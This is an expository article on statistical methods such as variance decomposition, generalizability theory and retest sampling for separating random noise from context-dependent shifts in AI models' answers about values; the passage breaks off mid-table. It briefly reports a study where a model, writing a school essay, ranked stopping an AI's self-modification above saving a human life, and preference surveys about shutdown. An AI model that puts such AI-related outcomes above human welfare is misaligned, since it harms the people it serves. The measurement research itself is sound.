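# Statistical methods for telling noise from context-dependence in AI models' answers about values

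## Why a model's answers about values vary, and why the cause matters

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about right and wrong, politics and the worth of different outcomes. Researchers use these answers to study what values a model expresses, collecting them through surveys, dilemmas and long series of choices between two options, much as pollsters and psychologists do with people. But a model's answers often change when someone repeats the question. Some of this variation is random, and some depends on the setting in which the question comes up. A model that had different values in different settings would produce the second kind, but so would several less interesting mechanisms. The methods for telling these causes apart come mostly from psychology and survey research.

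*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) uses the example "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" A chat model might answer yes, and then no when sent exactly the same text again. It might also change its answer when the question is reworded as "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?", or when it comes up while the model is drafting a school essay. On most topics, Moore and colleagues found large models about as consistent as their 165 human participants, or more so. But chat models, like the people, gave much less consistent answers to related questions about euthanasia than to questions about women's rights.

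### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, write this as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far (the prompt plus whatever the model has already written) and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training has fixed. Software then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is known as greedy decoding and in principle gives the same text every time. Or it can draw a token at random according to the probabilities.

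A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3. It answers yes 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 85% at 0.5 and about 60% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of yes answers approaches 100%.

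A single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution, and researchers want to know the whole distribution. Greedy decoding doesn't show it, because the output is "Yes" every time whether the probability of "Yes" is 51% or 99%. Perfect repetition at temperature zero is thus no evidence of a firm view.

Models that reason in writing before they answer add a further layer, because every token of the reasoning is a draw too. An early sentence about a patient's autonomy may make "Yes" more likely, and one about pressure on vulnerable people may make it less so. The overall probability of a yes is an average over every line of reasoning $r$ the model could have written:

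$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

How much a model's answers vary across repeated runs depends on the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times per query at a temperature of 0.2. The models were highly consistent on mathematics but gave inconsistent answers to more than half the queries that asked them to predict the emoji for a tweet. Predicting emoji is a rough stand-in for answering questions about values. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, is closer to the subject. The share of scenarios in which a model gave the same answer all five times ranged from 52.6% to 93.6%, depending on the model.

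### Runs, wordings, contexts and instruments

A *run* is one answer from a model to one exact prompt, so sending the euthanasia question twenty times in identical words gives twenty runs. A *wording* is one of several phrasings meant to ask the same question, like the two quoted above. "Do you believe that euthanasia should be legalized?" is a different question, since someone can object to euthanasia morally without wanting the law to forbid it. A *context* is the task, audience, speaker or language that surrounds the question, such as the school essay or a conversation in Japanese. An *instrument* is the format the researcher uses to collect the answer. Moore and colleagues used two, a multiple-choice question and an open-ended one, and had another model classify the stance of each open-ended reply.

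Instruments need their own category because they can greatly affect the results. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, in five formats. These included a choice between two outcomes, a rate for trading one outcome for another, and a prediction of the model's own next choice. When Hung divided the variance among its sources, 87.6% of what distinguished one model from another depended on the format. *DelegationBench* also found wide differences in how much the format affected each model. Across five equivalent formats, the share of scenarios in which a model chose to act moved by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

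The models that gave more consistent answers across runs also shifted less across formats. One reason may be that a model near an even split is easier to sway. The same shift in log-odds that raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 62% raises a 95% chance only to 97%.

*Noise* is variation that no recorded feature of the prompt predicts in new data. *Structured context-dependence* is variation that follows the context and recurs with new runs and new wordings. One model might answer yes to the euthanasia question half the time in every context, while another answers yes 90% of the time in news articles and 10% of the time in school essays. With equal numbers of each task, both models average 50% yes, so only a breakdown by context can distinguish them.

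The word "recorded" in the first definition is important. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave models dilemmas with two options and swapped the labels A and B on half the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 under each order, so each option got half the choices. To anyone who hadn't recorded the order, those choices would look random, even though the order predicts every one of them.

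A researcher who compares enough contexts will find some that differ by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no real effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models compare countries (which has better "vibes", which is more democratic) either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context shifted the choices significantly in 22 of 60 tests, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. The temperature result is about what chance would produce, the paraphrase result isn't clearly above that, and the context result is far above it.

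### What could lie behind a predictable shift

Trhlik and colleagues read their results as showing a "context-indexed family of stances". The stronger hypothesis that matters here, *context-indexed values*, is that a model has a stable value for each kind of context instead of one value for all of them. In the study's most striking case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the task of writing a school essay, and for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

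Psychologists have also argued over whether variation in people's behaviour is noise. For much of the twentieth century, they looked for traits that showed up alike in every situation and treated the rest as error to average away. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) proposed instead that the pattern of variation may itself be stable, in the form "if this situation, then this behaviour". Its evidence came from a summer camp where observers watched children for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how they behaved in five situations, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. The researchers scored each child against the norm for each situation, which removed the effect the situation had on children in general. If only general traits and error were at work, the remaining profiles from two separate samples of a child's behaviour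 should have had an average correlation of zero. The average was .47 for verbal aggression and .41 for compliance, though only .19 for friendly, helpful talk.

The step that removes the common effect also applies to models. All five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested shifted towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script. A shift that every model shares may have more to do with video scripts than with any one model.

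Another possible explanation is that there is *no stable value* to find. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), reached this conclusion about much of the American electorate. Researchers had asked the same people the same policy questions in three interviews, each about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers from the first interview also predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did, whereas if people had gradually changed their minds, the second would have been the better predictor. Converse proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. If so, agreement of 13 in 20 implies that about 30% have a fixed opinion. Converse's model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question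 about government versus private enterprise in areas like housing and electric power, but it fitted the other questions less well.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make a similar case about language models. When they reversed the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asked for a number instead of the option's text, the answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. Sampling can hardly be the main cause of these shifts, because they ran the models at temperature zero. An average shift that follows the order of the options is also not random in the sense used here. It is evidence against a stable value that the survey can measure, but a habit in how the model answers would explain it about as well.

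A more hopeful reply to Converse was that people have stable attitudes but vague survey questions measure them badly. The equivalent view for models is *one value plus error*. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) assumed this when they fitted a single scale of preferences to each of 23 models and treated the remaining inconsistencies as random. Zhang and colleagues also describe answers as varying around a stable centre, but they deny that the variation is random noise and attribute it to the model's built-in dispositions, the prompt and the model's reasoning. Their denial seems too strong when the prompts and settings are identical, because then only random sampling can make the answers differ.

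Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts of the public. "Measurement error" made up half or more of the variance in typical attitude questions, and nobody could say what it consisted of. They proposed that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind, with recent thoughts more likely to come up. In May, one teacher they interviewed wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The theory also explains predictable shifts, such as those caused by question order. In a Cold War survey experiment, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked about American reporters in Russia.

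A model with several competing values would behave in much the same way. Its answers would vary from run to run in a fixed context, and they would also shift with the context, because a news article and a school essay make different considerations prominent. So a regular shift doesn't by itself show that the model has a separate value for each context.

The last rival, *response style*, is a tendency to answer in a certain way, such as agreeing or choosing the first option, whatever the question asks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool would be a wise choice, and then whether it would be unwise or a mistake. Some models kept the same stance by switching from mostly no to mostly yes. Others answered no both times, so they seemed reluctant to use the tool under the first wording and eager under the second. Response style can also vary with the setting. In tests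 by Won and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 mostly chose the same letter under both orders of the options on 61% of the dilemmas when it ran through a command-line client without reasoning, and on 22% with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model would do so on about a third of them by chance.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft end-of-life leaflets for patients, and has asked it the bare euthanasia question a hundred times and counted 60 yeses. If the model has one value plus error, that figure is a fair guide to how the leaflets will lean, and more runs will make it more precise. If the model's values are context-indexed, the hospital has tested the wrong context. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question behaves as a context of its own, and often as an outlier. If the model has competing values, any one leaflet may lean either way, depending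 on which considerations the instructions raise, so the hospital would do well to spell out the ones it wants covered. If the yeses reflect a habit of agreeing, they aren't evidence of the model's view on euthanasia, and asking the reversed question would quickly show this. If the model has no stable value, more questioning won't help, and the hospital has to specify the position it wants and check every draft.

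Choosing among these explanations requires three tests. The first is whether the shift recurs in new runs, as the children's profiles did in a second sample of their behaviour. The second is whether a researcher can predict the shift for wordings and questions that weren't used to find it. The third is whether the shift is about values or about how the model gives its answers, since a fixed preference for the letter B can pass the first two tests perfectly. Even a shift that tracks content may come from the model's guess at what a user expects in a school essay or a Reddit post, a possibility that Trhlik and colleagues leave open.

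## How variance decomposition separates the sources

Variance decomposition divides the spread in a set of answers into parts due to differences between contexts, wordings and runs. To apply it to yes-or-no answers, a researcher codes each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The average is then the share of yeses, and the variance is the average squared distance of the answers from that share.

Suppose a researcher asks one question in several contexts, tries several wordings in each context and collects several runs of each exact prompt. The law of total variance splits the variance of an answer $Y$ like this:

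$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_c\big(E[Y\mid c]\big)}_{\text{contexts}}+\underbrace{E_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_w(E[Y\mid c,w])\big]}_{\text{wordings within a context}}+\underbrace{E_{c,w}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid c,w)\big]}_{\text{runs of one prompt}}$$

Here $c$ is the context, $w$ is the wording and $E$ is an average. The contexts term is the variance of the share of yeses across contexts. The wordings term is the variance of that share across wordings within the same context, averaged over contexts. The runs term is the variance among answers to one exact prompt, averaged over prompts. The terms always add up to the total variance.

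*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies a two-part variance decomposition to benchmarks, splitting the variance in scores into variance between questions and variance between runs of the same question. Wang points out that nobody can measure the variance between runs directly in people, because they can't forget what they thought last time. A language model starts each run afresh, so researchers can measure this variance by asking the same question again.

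With yes-or-no answers, the runs term depends only on how often the model says yes. If the answer $Y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the model says yes to a prompt with probability $p$, the variance among its runs is $p(1-p)$. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average of $Y^2$ is $p$, and subtracting the square of the average leaves $p-p^2$. The variance is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. It is zero only if the model gives the same answer every time. On a rating scale, the average doesn't determine the variance, because a model can average 4 out of 7 either by answering 4 on every run or by mixing higher and lower ratings.

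### Four models that say yes half the time

Imagine four artificial models that each say yes to a question half the time, so the total variance is 0.25 for all of them.

- The *coin model* says yes with probability 0.5 in every context and wording.
- The *context model* says yes with probability 0.9 in context A and 0.1 in context B.
- The *wording model* ignores the context. It says yes with probability 0.9 under half the wordings and 0.1 under the other half.
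- The *hidden-order model* picks one of two rankings of values at random on each run, such as autonomy above the preservation of life or the reverse. One ranking favours yes and the other favours no, and the model gives the favoured answer with probability 0.9.

For the context model, the variance among runs is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in either context. The shares of yeses in A and B each differ from the overall share of 0.5 by 0.4, so the variance between contexts is 0.4² = 0.16. The wording model has the same variances, except that the 0.16 is between wordings.

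| Artificial model | Contexts | Wordings | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Context | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Wording | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Hidden-order | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

So the decomposition separates the coin, context and wording models. Real tests can also have equal averages but different variance components. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One was word problems about tables of data, and the other required judging whether arguments were logically valid. Scores varied more from question to question on the table problems, while the models were less consistent on the arguments when they answered the same question again.

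Variance decomposition can't distinguish the hidden-order model from the coin model, however many runs are collected, because the two have the same variance components. The hidden-order model picks a new ranking on each run, so its chance of saying yes is always ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and its answers to a single question have exactly the distribution of coin flips. This is a serious gap because the hidden-order model is a simple version of the competing considerations that Zaller and Feldman proposed for people.

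Asking two questions in the same run distinguishes the coin model from the hidden-order model. Suppose the model answers both questions in one reply, and each ranking favours the same answer to both. The coin model's two answers agree half the time. The hidden-order model's answers agree when both follow the chosen ranking or both depart from it, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Both answers are yes with probability 0.41, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The covariance is therefore 0.16, and dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.64. With many such questions in each reply, a researcher can treat the run as a separate source of variance, and the hidden-order model's variance again splits into 0.16 between runs and 0.09 within them.

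If a ranking favours yes on one question and no on the other, the correlation is −0.64, so the researcher has to look at correlations between particular questions as well as whether some runs contain more yeses overall. A model can also read its first answer while writing its second. A coin model that repeated its previous answer 82% of the time would produce the same correlation of 0.64 without having any values. A third question would help distinguish the two explanations. Under the hidden-order model, the first and third answers also correlate at 0.64, but if each answer only copies the one before it 82% of the time, that correlation falls to 0.64² = 0.41.

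### Questions, contexts and their interactions

Studies of values usually ask about many issues, which makes a fuller model possible. Sentence templates such as "Do you think that X is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is X morally acceptable?" work for many values of X. A researcher can therefore put every question into every wording and every context. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The crossed random-effects model for run $r$ of question $q$ in context $c$ and wording $w$ is

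$$Y_{qcwr}=\mu+\alpha_q+\beta_c+\gamma_w+(\alpha\beta)_{qc}+(\alpha\gamma)_{qw}+(\beta\gamma)_{cw}+(\alpha\beta\gamma)_{qcw}+\varepsilon_{qcwr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall share of yeses and every other term is a deviation that averages zero. The model assumes that these deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_Y=\sigma^2_q+\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_w+\sigma^2_{qc}+\sigma^2_{qw}+\sigma^2_{cw}+\sigma^2_{qcw}+\sigma^2_\varepsilon$$

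| Component | What it would mean for values if it were large |
|---|---|
| Question, $\sigma^2_q$ | The model favours some things and opposes others in every context and wording, as it would with one stable set of values. |
| Context, $\sigma^2_c$ | Some contexts produce more yeses on all questions alike, perhaps because the model is more agreeable there. |
| Wording, $\sigma^2_w$ | Some templates draw more yeses whatever the question. |
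| Question by context, $\sigma^2_{qc}$ | A context changes the answers to some questions and not others, or moves them in opposite directions. |
| Question by wording, $\sigma^2_{qw}$ | A template changes the answers to particular questions, possibly because it changes what they mean. |
| Context by wording, $\sigma^2_{cw}$ | A template has more effect in some contexts than in others. |
| All three, $\sigma^2_{qcw}$ | One exact prompt has a leaning of its own, which recurs in new runs but not in new wordings. |
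| Runs, $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ | The model gives different answers to the same prompt. |

The question-by-context interaction matters most for context-indexed values. If a model gave autonomy more weight in news articles than in school essays, its answers about euthanasia should change between the two, but its answers about animal experiments should stay roughly the same. An increase in yes answers on both topics would look more like a general tendency to agree.

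A researcher can easily miss this interaction. Consider a *reversing model*, a slight change to the context model. In context A it answers yes with probability 0.9 to half the questions and 0.1 to the rest, and in context B it does the opposite. The average is then 50% yes in each context and for each question. A researcher who compared only the overall share of yeses in A and B would mistake it for a model that answers by coin flip, although the question-by-context interaction accounts for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25.

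Something similar happens with people. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, a review of the statistical theory behind these models, describe a study in which two interviewers each questioned the same 20 disaster survivors and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance components were 1.84 for survivors, 0.49 for interviewers and 1.82 for the survivor-by-interviewer interaction. Which survivors seemed anxious therefore depended heavily on who was asking, while any tendency for one interviewer to find more anxiety in everybody had a smaller effect. Brennan (1992), in another introduction with the same title, explains such an interaction as roughly the extent to which people's relative order changes between conditions. For a language model, the equivalent is a change in which questions get the most yeses.

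An interaction can also be an artefact of measuring in percentages. Equal shifts in log-odds move a share of yeses near 50% much further than one near 95%, so a context that makes the AI model slightly more agreeable on every question will register as a question-by-context interaction in the statistical model above. Fitting the statistical model to log-odds instead deals with this particular problem. The choice of scale can matter a lot when nearly all the answers are the same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had several models judge whether chatbot responses were safe, and 94% of the ratings were "safe". The interaction between responses and judges made up 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale. Comparing such percentages between studies with very different shares of yeses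 would be unwise.

Researchers also need at least two runs of each prompt to separate the three-way interaction from randomness. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons on seven tasks, using several prompting methods. They had one score for each combination of transcript, task, model and method, so they could not separate the highest-order interaction from the leftover noise. In simpler analyses, taking one run per prompt causes a worse problem, because randomness can look like an effect of wording. If someone asks the coin model a question once in each of ten wordings, about half the answers will be yes, and the wording will seem to have made the difference. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares taking one run per prompt to the "fixed-effect fallacy"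 in experimental psychology, in which researchers treat a random sample as if it were the thing they wanted to measure.

### Intraclass correlation and the generalizability coefficient

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance that lies between groups:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

With contexts as the groups, the intraclass correlation is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64 for the context model and zero for the coin and wording models. With wordings as the groups, it is 0.64 for the wording model. The intraclass correlation is also the expected correlation between two answers from the same group. This is why the hidden-order model's answers to two questions in the same run correlated at 0.64, since the run was the group.

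An intraclass correlation is meaningless unless the researcher names the groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that in research on people, the correlation often reflects real differences between the places or groups they come from. When the data are repeated runs of one model, it instead reflects randomness in the model's replies, so the runs are not equivalent to separate respondents.

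An intraclass correlation of 0.64 describes the reliability of single answers, but researchers usually work with averages, which are more reliable. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory for this case in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). It gives each source of error its own variance component, whereas earlier test theory divided a score into a true part and a single error term. A researcher can therefore calculate how averaging over more wordings or more runs changes the total error.

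The theory starts from the *universe score*, the average a researcher would get by using every acceptable wording, run and other condition of measurement. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, drawing on a 2001 textbook, defines the generalizability coefficient as

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{\sigma^2(\tau)+\sigma^2(\delta)}$$

where $\sigma^2(\tau)$ is the variance of universe scores and $\sigma^2(\delta)$ is the variance of the errors that affect comparisons between them. To find $\sigma^2(\delta)$, the researcher divides each error component by the number of conditions in the average. For the context model with $n$ runs in each context, the coefficient is

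$$\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.09/n}$$

which is 0.64 for one run, 0.88 for four and 0.95 for ten. For the coin model it is zero however many runs there are, since its contexts don't differ.

The wording model also has a coefficient of zero when both contexts use the same wordings. But if a researcher words the question one way in context A and another way in context B, and the model treats those wordings differently, the results will look exactly like the context model's. Ten runs in each context will then give an apparent coefficient of 0.95 for a difference caused by wording.

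Generalizability theory also has a stricter coefficient, the *index of dependability*, for claims about levels. If a template adds ten percentage points to every question, the questions stay in the same order, so the error variance $\sigma^2(\delta)$ leaves that effect out. But the effect matters for a claim that a model approves of euthanasia 60% of the time, so the index of dependability also counts the main effects of wordings and other conditions as error. In Brennan's standard example, a writing test with three essay topics and two raters, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74 and the index of dependability is 0.68.

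### Fixed and random factors

A factor is *random* if the researcher regards its levels as a sample from a larger set and wants conclusions about the whole set, and *fixed* if the levels in the study are the only ones of interest. Messing treats questions and wordings as random, because a benchmark could have used others just as good, and treats models and temperatures as fixed, because researchers choose those on purpose. Keller and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions.

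The between-context variance of 0.16 in the context model assumes that A and B are the only contexts that matter. If they are a random sample of two from a larger population, the usual estimate of the population's variance divides by one less than the number of contexts, which gives 0.32.

It also changes what counts as error. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of many things a model approves of most, and averages over $n_c$ contexts, $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ runs of each prompt. With every factor random, the generalizability coefficient for the questions is

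$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{qc}}{n_c}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{qw}}{n_w}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{qcw}}{n_cn_w}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_cn_wn_r}}$$

The question-by-context interaction appears only in the denominator, so the coefficient treats selective context-dependence as error. If the researcher fixes the contexts, $\sigma^2_{qc}/n_c$ also enters the numerator and counts as signal. In Brennan's writing test, fixing the essay topics moves 0.05 of variance from error to signal and raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, even though the essays and ratings are the same.

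The "one value plus error" hypothesis fits with random contexts, and context-indexed values fit with fixed ones. The researcher chooses between these when setting up the formula, so a high or low coefficient can't decide between the two hypotheses. The variance components are more useful evidence, particularly the size of $\sigma^2_{qc}$ compared with $\sigma^2_q$. For fixed contexts, Brennan also describes a multivariate version of the theory that gives each object of measurement several universe scores. Applied to a model, it could give each question one score per context, which is close to what the context-indexed hypothesis proposes.

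Fixing a factor limits the findings to the levels chosen, so a researcher who fixes the contexts at news articles and school essays learns nothing about video scripts. Researchers also cannot fix every factor, because the measurement would then have no error by definition, a result that Brennan calls nonsensical.

Wordings can be treated as random only if they all measure the same thing. Messing asks that different versions of a prompt keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By that standard, swapping a yes-or-no question for a seven-point scale changes the instrument and belongs in a separate term. Many studies fix the wording without meaning to. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calculates its confidence intervals by resampling its 225 short scenarios and explicitly excludes variation between prompts, so the intervals show only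 how much the results might change with other scenarios.

### Estimating the components from a limited number of answers

The artificial models had known probabilities. With real models, researchers have only a limited number of answers, and the obvious way to calculate the components gives biased results. Suppose someone runs the coin model ten times in each of many contexts. The true share of yeses is 50% in every context, but the observed shares will vary by chance, with a variance of 0.25 / 10 = 0.025. A researcher who doesn't correct for this will attribute a tenth of the total variance to context, or a fifth with only five runs per context.

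The standard remedy is to subtract the variance that luck alone would produce. For contexts with $n$ runs each, the estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2_c=\frac{MS_{\text{between}}-MS_{\text{within}}}{n}$$

where $MS_{\text{within}}$, the mean square within contexts, is the average variance among runs in the same context, and $MS_{\text{between}}$ is $n$ times the variance of the observed shares. If context has no effect, the two should be about equal.

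Because of the subtraction, an estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't. Suppose the coin model gives five yeses in ten runs in each of two contexts. The mean square between contexts is zero and the one within them is 0.278, so the estimated component is −0.028. With this design, the coin model produces a negative estimate about 73% of the time. Shavelson and Webb report that Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing such estimates with zero, which is sensible when the cause is luck. However, this makes the estimated variance too high on average, because it raises the negative estimates and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

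Shavelson and Webb name a second cause of negative estimates, a statistical model that doesn't fit the data. This happens with the reversing model. In the random-effects model, the question component equals the covariance between answers to the same question in different contexts. The reversing model's share of yeses on any question is 0.4 above average in one context and 0.4 below it in the other, so this covariance is −0.16. With many questions and runs, the estimates are about −0.16 for questions, 0.32 for the question-by-context interaction and 0.09 for runs, which still add up to 0.25. Changing the −0.16 to zero would hide that the reversing model's answers in one context are the opposite of its answers in the other. Before discarding a clearly negative question component, a researcher should plot each question's share of yeses in one context against its share in another.

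Even positive estimates can be very imprecise, a problem that Shavelson and Webb call the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory. Their formula for the sampling error implies that, with many runs and normally distributed context effects, the standard error of an estimated context component is roughly $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$ times the component's true size, where $k$ is the number of contexts. That is 71% with five contexts, as in the study by Trhlik and colleagues, and still 32% with twenty. Thousands of extra runs don't reduce this error, because it comes from having too few contexts. Treating the contexts as fixed removes the problem, but the results then apply only to the contexts tested.

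The temperature setting can also shift variance from one component to another. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.51 under half the wordings and 0.49 under the rest. At a temperature of 1, each answer is nearly a coin flip, and the wordings component is 0.0001. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), the model always says yes to the first half of the wordings and no to the rest, so the runs component falls to zero and the wordings component rises to 0.25. A decomposition at temperature zero may therefore show large, perfectly repeatable effects of wording or context in a model that is close to indifferent.

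### Separating intent from phrasing

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, used the three-part formula to study whether models respond to what users want or to how they phrase it. They replaced the contexts in the formula above with *intents*, meaning different requests that share a common structure. They asked for rough estimates, such as how long people wait each day for a particular thing, and changed the intent by changing the thing. They then divided each part by the total variance to get three shares that sum to one: *intent sensitivity*, *articulation sensitivity* (the effect of phrasing) and *model uncertainty* (the variance among runs).

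The hard part was varying the phrasing without changing the meaning. Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 translate each question through two other languages and back into English, discard versions whose meaning had changed, and keep ten that differed as much as possible. They then put 24 questions from each of five subject areas to five Llama and Gemma models. Each question had 12 intents and ten phrasings. They aimed for 25 responses to every combination and collected about 1.77 million responses in all. On average, intent accounted for about 39% of the variance, phrasing for 16% and repeated runs for 46%.

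Some individual results closely resemble the artificial models. When Llama 3B estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times, 93% of the variance lay between runs, much as with the coin model. When Llama 70B estimated waiting times, 76% lay between intents, as in the context model, with intents in place of contexts. For one question about how many hours a month a city's planning department spends on various activities, phrasing accounted for 69%, which matches the wording model's pattern. Some phrasings of the same request produced answers of around 40 hours, and others produced many answers above 100.

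The study also shows why the runs component should stay in the analysis. Kunievsky and Evans calculated how much of the variance explained by the prompt was due to intent rather than phrasing. This share was higher for the two smallest models than for the three larger ones. But intent explained only about 20% of the smaller models' total variance, compared with around 50% for the larger models. Phrasing had little effect on the smaller models because the prompt as a whole had little effect on them. A ratio of context effects to wording effects could likewise make a noisy model look principled.

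Kunievsky and Evans avoided the bias from small samples by fitting a mixed-effects model, which pulls the averages of prompts with few responses towards the overall average. Their results hardly changed when they kept only five responses per prompt instead of 25. They advise against calculating the components directly from raw averages unless most prompts have at least 20 to 30 responses. However, their model treats phrasings as nested within intents, so its phrasing component combines the effects of phrasings that push every estimate up or down with the effects of phrasings that affect only some intents. A crossed model would separate the two.

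Kunievsky and Evans's phrasing component may also include small changes of meaning. Two people checked a sample of the paraphrases, and one judged that 95% kept the original intent, the other 91%. Kunievsky and Evans argue that these changes matter little for comparing models, since every model received the same paraphrases. They matter more for estimating the component's absolute size, and probably more still for questions about values, where replacing "acceptable" with "permissible" may change a careful person's answer.

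For answers that have no natural numerical order, *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, can replace variance. It also splits into parts for intent, phrasing and runs, but the shares depend on the measure. For the context model, context accounts for 64% of the variance but 53% of the entropy. Either measure works when the only possible answers are yes and no. Entropy becomes useful when models also refuse to answer, because a refusal has no obvious place on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring a refusal as 0.5 treats it as halfway between no and yes, and dropping it could remove the contexts in which the model behaves differently.

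## Asking the same question again: retest reliability and answer distributions

Psychologists measure a questionnaire's test-retest reliability by giving it to the same people twice, often some weeks apart, and correlating the two sets of scores. This correlation can mislead, because changes in the people between tests can lower it and memory of their earlier answers can raise it. People also vary from one moment to the next. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) lists lapses of focus and the effects of earlier questions among the reasons someone may answer the same reasoning problem differently when it is repeated.

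A fixed language model keeps no memory between runs and does not change, so a second answer is another draw from the same distribution, whether it comes a minute or a month later. A retest therefore measures the spread of the model's answers. If the model answers yes with probability $p$, two runs agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 98% when $p$ is 0.99, 82% when it is 0.9 and 50% when it is 0.5. The rate at which runs in the same context disagree is also the baseline for any experiment that changes the context.

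Stability over time is a separate matter because it depends on whether the model has changed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* lists silent updates among the causes of retest differences, since a company can alter a hosted model without renaming it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, describes a model whose behaviour changed while its identifier stayed the same. Detecting such a change takes many runs on each date. If a model says yes in nine of ten runs in March and six of ten in June, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

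### Estimating the distribution from repeated runs

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is the historical starting point for measuring a model's moral choices as a distribution. Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. They defined the *action likelihood* as the total probability of all the texts a model could write that express a given choice:

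$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{s\,\in\,c(a)}p(s\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the scenario, $a$ is an action and $c(a)$ is the set of texts that amount to choosing it. Nobody can list all those texts, so the researchers sampled replies at a temperature of 1, used rules to match each reply to an action, and counted the replies for each action. They sampled each question form ten times for the ambiguous scenarios and five times for the clear ones.

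The standard error of a proportion $p$ estimated from $n$ runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If every run gives the same answer, the other answer could still have a probability as high as the value in the last column of this table, at 95% confidence.

| Runs | Standard error if $p=0.5$ | Standard error if $p=0.9$ | Other answer's highest probability after a unanimous result |
|---|---|---|---|
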